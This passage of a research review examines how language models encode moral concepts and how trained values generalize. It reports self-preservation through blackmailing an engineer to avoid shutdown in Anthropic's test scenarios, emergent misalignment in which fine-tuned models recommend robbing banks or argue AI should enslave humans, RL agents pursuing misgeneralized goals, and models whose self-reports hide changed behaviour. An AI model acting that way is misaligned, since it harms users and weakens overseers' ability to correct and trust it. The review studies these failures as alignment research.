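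Neither arrangement shows whether the models encode harm. Reblitz-Richardson's probes could detect all six foundations from the first layer, before a model has done much with the sentence, so static word embeddings might do nearly as well. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the activations for moral sentences without using the labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations (0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). A probe can easily find the differences between foundations, but those differences account for little of the variation in the activations.

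### Harm in models' answers

Behavioural tests can set one kind of harm against another. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gave 90 dilemmas to ten models with 4 to 26 billion parameters. In one dilemma, pushing a large person off a footbridge would stop a trolley from killing five others. Without further instructions, nine of the ten models prioritised avoiding direct harm over reducing total harm.

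In the footbridge case, a model that judged acts only by their total effects would push. Not pushing is therefore evidence against simple harm-counting, but not against harm-based judgment in general, since many people also refuse to push. It could also reflect general caution, because Singh and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as doing nothing, which in this case is the same outcome as obeying a rule against killing.

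The researchers then gave the models explicit priorities to follow. Models did better with categorical rules, such as not directly harming a human, than with instructions to minimize the number harmed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models recognize moral red lines more easily than they compare harms. This is consistent with the models having learned which acts people forbid. But the researchers warn that scores for different sets of priorities aren't comparable, which weakens the conclusion. The prompts listed the consequences of each action, so the test measured how models rank harms, not whether they can predict them.

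Asking the same question in another language changes only the usage context, not the harm. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared moral ratings in nine languages. When the scenarios were ambiguous, prompts in Danish and Japanese drew harsher ratings of officials who exploit the public than prompts in Hindi and Bengali did. The ratings roughly tracked perceived corruption in the countries where each language is spoken. If the translations meant the same thing, the difference must come from what speakers of each language write. But nine languages and 15 ambiguous scenarios are few for finding such a pattern, and the breakdown by type of scenario was exploratory.

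### Weighing the three readings

Sensitivity to vocabulary explains many of the results that look most like evidence of moral concepts, including the features that follow the word "morally" and Shi's style probe. It doesn't easily explain why the same ten heads matter when the prompt contains no moral word or when the scenarios come from an independent benchmark.

Evidence for a harm-based structure is weaker. The best evidence is the seatbelt twins, which show that models distinguish harm to others from harm to oneself. But if harm were the basis of all evaluation, the heads should matter less for badly trimmed hedges than for cruelty, and they matter at least as much.

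The small and medium-sized models are best described as having a largely shared evaluation system, with some information about which norm applies. The closed models' accurate grammar ratings suggest that more capable models may keep some kinds of value more separate. The degree of sharing matters for training because changing a shared system could unintentionally affect other verdicts.

A shared system could still base its verdicts on harm, rules or the tone of the surrounding text. Turiel's question about authority would help separate these, but none of the experiments above changed a rule while keeping the act and its effects fixed. Researchers could tell a model that a school allows both pajamas and hitting, then see whether its verdicts change and which activations change with them. If the model represents hitting as wrong because of its effects, only the verdict on pajamas should change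 much. The actual test would need different examples, because the training data probably includes descriptions of Turiel's work that mention hitting and pajamas.

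## How trained values and goals extend to new situations

Developers can't show a model every situation it will meet, so the values they train have to apply beyond the training data. In value generalization, training on one value or behaviour also changes what a model does where other values are at stake. If a model bases a value on the effects of actions, it should apply that value to harms that nobody has named, but not to harmless acts that merely sound bad. If it bases the value on how people use words, it should apply it to whatever people write about in similar ways, and miss unfamiliar harms. Most of the language model experiments below use open models with 4 to 110 billion parameters. The others mainly use GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have replaced. The experiments on learned goals use much simpler agents that play a video game or navigate mazes.

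### One rule extended in two ways

Suppose developers train a model on conversations in which users ask for help taking heroin, and the model declines and warns them that they might stop breathing. The model could learn to refuse help with anything that might stop a person's breathing, or it could learn to refuse requests that sound like talk about illegal drugs. Both rules fit the training conversations, but they would lead the model to respond differently to some new requests.

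| New request | Rule tied to effects | Rule tied to usage |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking a whole bottle of codeine cough syrup | declines | may help |
| Taking a new opioid known only by its chemical name | declines | may help |
| Writing about "heroin chic" in 1990s fashion | helps | may decline |
| Giving naloxone to a friend who has taken heroin | helps | may decline |
| Taking cocaine at a party | may help | declines |

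The rule tied to effects does better in the first four rows. The mistake about naloxone could kill someone, and a model could easily make it because people mention naloxone and heroin together.

The last row shows how conventional usage can help. Cocaine often kills by disturbing the heart, so a rule about breathing can miss it. But people discuss cocaine and heroin together, and British law puts them in the same class, partly because of dangers that never came up in the training conversations. Conventions often reflect human judgments that nobody has spelled out for the model.

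Values also limit how an agent may pursue a goal. An agent that cared only about preventing deaths from slowed breathing might cancel the morphine prescriptions of dying patients. That would serve the goal, but hardly anyone would endorse it. A value tied to usage would be more likely to rule it out, since people write about withholding pain relief as cruelty. A value tied to effects depends on listing the right effects and on the model predicting them correctly.

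### Which values spread to which

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of how values spread. The researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, and trained copies of four Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models (7 to 32 billion parameters) on one value at a time. Some copies learned by imitating example answers, and others learned from pairs of answers in which one fitted the value better. The main analysis covers the 49 values that had enough pairs.

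To test the copies, the researchers used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Another language model scored how well each action fitted the value in question. Let a be a model's average score on some value before training on a different one, and a′ its score afterwards. The transfer G is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises

G = (a′ − a) / a if the score falls

For example, suppose a model scores 0.6 on honesty. If training on kindness raises the score to 0.8, it closes half of the gap to 1, so G is 0.5. If the training lowers the score to 0.3, the model loses half of its original score, so G is −0.5.

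The researchers then tried to predict G from how similar each pair of values looked before any training. They measured success with a rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the pairs by similarity gives the same order as ranking them by transfer, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Similarity is the same in both directions, but training kindness might improve honesty more than training honesty improves kindness, so no similarity measure could reach a correlation above about 0.89.

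Similarity between the written definitions of two values had a correlation of only 0.05 with transfer. The best methods, which used the models' activations, reached 0.45. One of them represented each value as the difference between a model's average activations on answers that supported the value and on answers that opposed it.

This is good evidence against the simplest usage hypothesis, in which a value spreads to others that people define in similar words. It is weaker evidence that values spread according to their effects. Honest and dishonest answers have different consequences, but they also differ in tone and vocabulary, and the activations could reflect any of these differences. Liu and colleagues also tried a sentence encoder, which turns text into a vector and has no access to the trained model. It predicted transfer much better from the example answers than from the definitions,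 though not as well as the activations did. So part of the activations' advantage over the definitions came from using many examples of conduct instead of a short definition.

The results therefore favour the view that values spread according to how people and models act on them, but an account based on a richer form of usage would predict the same thing. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by writing answers with the same consequences in different tones, then checking which answers predict transfer. Even the best correlation leaves most of the variation in transfer unexplained.

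The activation measure also helped predict the behavior of models trained on several values at once. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a message that violated those values into the conversation as if the model had written it. Models trained on sets whose values had more similar activations were more likely to return to their values afterwards (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' definitions did not reliably predict this.

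Some behaviors seem to transfer more because they often occur together than because they have similar effects. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Comforting someone doesn't require agreeing with their false beliefs, but in conversation the two often go together.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

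Reinforcement learning can teach an agent skills that work in new situations and still give it the wrong goal. The best-known example is from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

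The agent was rewarded for touching the coin, but it learned to reach the end of the level because the two coincided during training. Researchers call this kind of shortcut goal misgeneralization. A classifier that relies on a shortcut only gives wrong answers, whereas an agent uses everything it has learned to pursue the wrong goal.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict from an agent's training history which goal it will learn. They trained small image-processing networks to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them to find a different object. They then put pairs of objects in a maze and recorded which one each agent reached first. Many of the objects had never been a goal.

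The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. A single score for each object, calculated separately for each agent, predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Shape usually affected the choice more than colour did, and goals from the first stage still affected behaviour after the second.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model inspired by theories of how animals learn associations. Each feature has a value, and an object's value V is the sum of its features' values. When the agent reaches one of the two objects, the chance that it chooses A over B follows the formula that reward models use for people's preferences, with V in place of the reward score.

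Training raises the values of the goal's features, faster for more noticeable features, until the whole goal reaches a fixed value. Suppose that value is 5 and that shape's value rises four times as fast as colour's. In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another, but this example leaves that out.

| Training | Cross | Diamond | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 4.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
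| Red cross, then red diamond | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Red diamond only | 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

After the first stage, a red diamond is already worth 1 because it is red, so the second stage adds only 4 more. The diamond shape therefore gains less than it would have without the earlier training. Nothing lowers the value of the cross. If this agent later sees a black cross and a black diamond, it will choose the cross 69% of the time, although its most recent training rewarded only diamonds.

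The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. When the researchers fitted them using only agents with one stage of training, the model still predicted the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounted for only a small part of the differences. The study used one kind of network and one training run per training history.

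The objects differed only in appearance, so the experiment can't show whether agents prefer causes to cues. It does suggest that a goal learned from a convenient cue can survive later training that rewards something else. If language models work similarly, associations from pretraining could keep shaping their values even after developers have trained them on better values.

### A narrow fault that spreads

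In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. The effect became known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not appear when the training data presented the insecure code as educational.

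The flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. But the educational version altered both the code's effects and its usage context. Insecure code in a lesson hurts nobody, while the same code could harm a customer who doesn't know about the flaws. People also write about lessons and sabotage differently.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, even though the only feedback was a score that rewarded wrong answers. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes adopted another identity, such as a "bad boy persona".

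Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to describe GPT-4o's activations in terms of 2.1 million features, so that they could see what fine-tuning had changed. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the original model with each of them. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly usually responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o talk like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other strong features concerned sarcasm.

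Some researchers propose that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more probable. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model misbehaves in other situations too.

### Villains and common causes

On this account, the model groups writing insecure code with robbing banks because the same sort of person would do both. This could be grouping by causal mechanism, since an intention to hurt people can lead someone to sabotage code, give dangerous medical advice and seek power. The intention is then a latent variable that causes all three, just as the time of year affects both skiing and Christmas shopping.

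The grouping could also follow usage, because the villain is a stock character. Writers make villains sarcastic and have them give speeches about ruling the world, which real saboteurs mostly avoid. Most bad medical advice comes from ignorance or haste, and rarely from people who want to dominate others. A model that had learned why people give bad advice should therefore become careless more often than megalomaniacal.

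Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the kinds of text that give rise to these features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Steering with a single feature made one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, give misaligned answers 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web pages for those that activated such features most. Many of these pages described fictional villains, domination or manipulation, while others shared only a mocking or cynical tone. The models' original training data isn't public, so the search shows which text activates the features but not which text produced them.

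Models fine-tuned on these pages often became incoherent but seldom misaligned. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages caused more misalignment, with up to 10.4% of answers misaligned. In the same model, pairs written from random pages led to 4.0%. The villainous content and its form therefore both matter. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role, which pages of ordinary web text don't do.

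The strongest evidence that networks organize concepts by conventional usage comes from training data that describe no harm. Earlier research had found that models can also become misaligned after training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on different data by finding the direction in each model's activations that separates good answers from bad ones. In Qwen2.5-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and from unpopular tastes had a cosine similarity of 0.80. The similarity between the directions from the medical advice and from the same advice rewritten as computer code was only 0.46.

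Changing the format therefore moved the direction further than replacing dangerous advice with bad taste in music. If the direction represented a value tied to harm, replacing the dangerous advice should have moved it further. The result fits better with a general representation of good and bad that covers both harm and taste, like the attention heads in the previous section that respond to badly trimmed hedges as well as cruelty. Part of the 0.80 may reflect the conversational format of both datasets, but format is also a form of usage.

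### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues reject the persona account. They measured the distance between 822 user prompts and the fine-tuning data in the models' activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts drew more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%.

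When the researchers prompted the original models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, they found no consistent relationship with distance. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. The contrast is less clear than the averages suggest, because the correlations for the prompted models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the prompted and fine-tuned models had almost the same correlation. Fine-tuning might also teach a model to play a villain mainly in conversations that resemble its training data, which would make both accounts partly right.

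Distance can't show whether networks organize concepts by mechanism or by usage either, since behaviour would spread to nearby concepts in both cases. The rewriting experiment indicates that format is part of what makes concepts near, because changing the format while preserving the content cut the effect roughly in half.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the original model partly determines where the misbehaviour appears. The activations that a prompt produced before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the later answers were. The researchers then varied the learning schedule when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, looking for a version that learned the advice without becoming broadly misaligned, but found none. In general, the better the models learned the narrow data, the more misaligned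 they became.

They also trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. It is hard to explain the effect of the upvoted answers by saying that the model learned to act like a villain, which suggests that further training can also weaken a model's earlier safety training. Weakened safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got similar results with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

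### Copied topics and formats

Some of the measured spread may not involve values. A model trained on risky financial advice might bring up investments when asked about its wishes, and a judge might mark the answer as misaligned. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that such cases are closer to overfitting. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets. A model trained on fiction answered serious questions with stories, and models trained to produce structured data replied in JSON or SQL. The standard judging method counted some of these answers as misaligned. When the researchers told the judge what the training data contained and asked it to look for a broader change in character, the measured misalignment rates fell.

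A researcher on the original experiment replied that the team had checked their judge by hand and given it a separate category for irrelevant code. He agreed that copied topics are a serious problem when comparing how misaligned different models are, but thought they mattered less for showing that the effect exists. This seems right for the clearest examples, since a model that recommends robbing a bank is not copying advice about cars.

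Format can also distort how easily the damage appears to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code almost completely restored a misaligned GPT-4o, and that correct health advice worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly fast recoveries in its own experiments but traces them largely to differences in the length of the training answers. After removing these differences, the researchers could again misalign and realign the models repeatedly. They used different data from Wang's team, so their result is a reason to check answer lengths in the GPT-4o experiment but doesn't refute it.

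### Training on reasons

If models extend a behaviour based on its surface features, explaining the reasons for it might help them extend it correctly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In their fictional scenarios, an AI agent could reach its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

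The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers to such scenarios, using hidden instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values and ethics. In these answers, the assistant still acted well but also explained its actions. Training on the best of these sets reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

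A very different dataset, in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas but never had to act in one itself, worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour than the models trained on scenarios like the original ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone when tested for it, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

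Claude revised every piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and without this step the misalignment rate was 19%. The unrevised advice presumably contained reasons too, so the quality of the reasons seems to have mattered more than their presence.

The experiment also doesn't show that the model had tied its values to effects. The hidden instructions for the best scenario answers were to oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people, which are largely norms. In the example Kutasov and colleagues print, the advice-trained model rejects blackmail partly because it would violate someone's privacy and partly because the company had followed a legitimate process. Training on reasons may have taught the model which considerations apply in a wider range of settings, whether those considerations concern harms or rules.

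Stories about well-behaved AI characters also helped, although they did not focus on blackmail. Combined with documents about the constitution, they reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude had treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. So here, too, the model's behaviour seems to depend partly on the kind of character it is playing.

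Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few conflicting examples can override principles taught through documents. They invented a trading company whose dispatchers choose ships either by a charter of seven rules or by profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. On decisions where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%.

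Descriptions of a rule also had only a weak effect on behaviour. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the rules, while the other two appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the documents raised the figure only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller still when the documents only described the two rules, without examples of dispatchers applying them.

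These results are compatible with Anthropic's because the methods differ. Kutasov's team attached reasons to particular decisions and did not mix in examples that rewarded the opposite conduct. The charter's rules were also invented, so a model had no independent knowledge of why they mattered. Knowing some arbitrary company rules doesn't help anyone guess another, whereas someone who understands why heroin is dangerous can work out most of what to say about a nitazene.

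After the 164 conflicting examples, the model could still recite the charter, and its answers favored rules over profit about as often as before. Asking the model only about its values would not have revealed the change.
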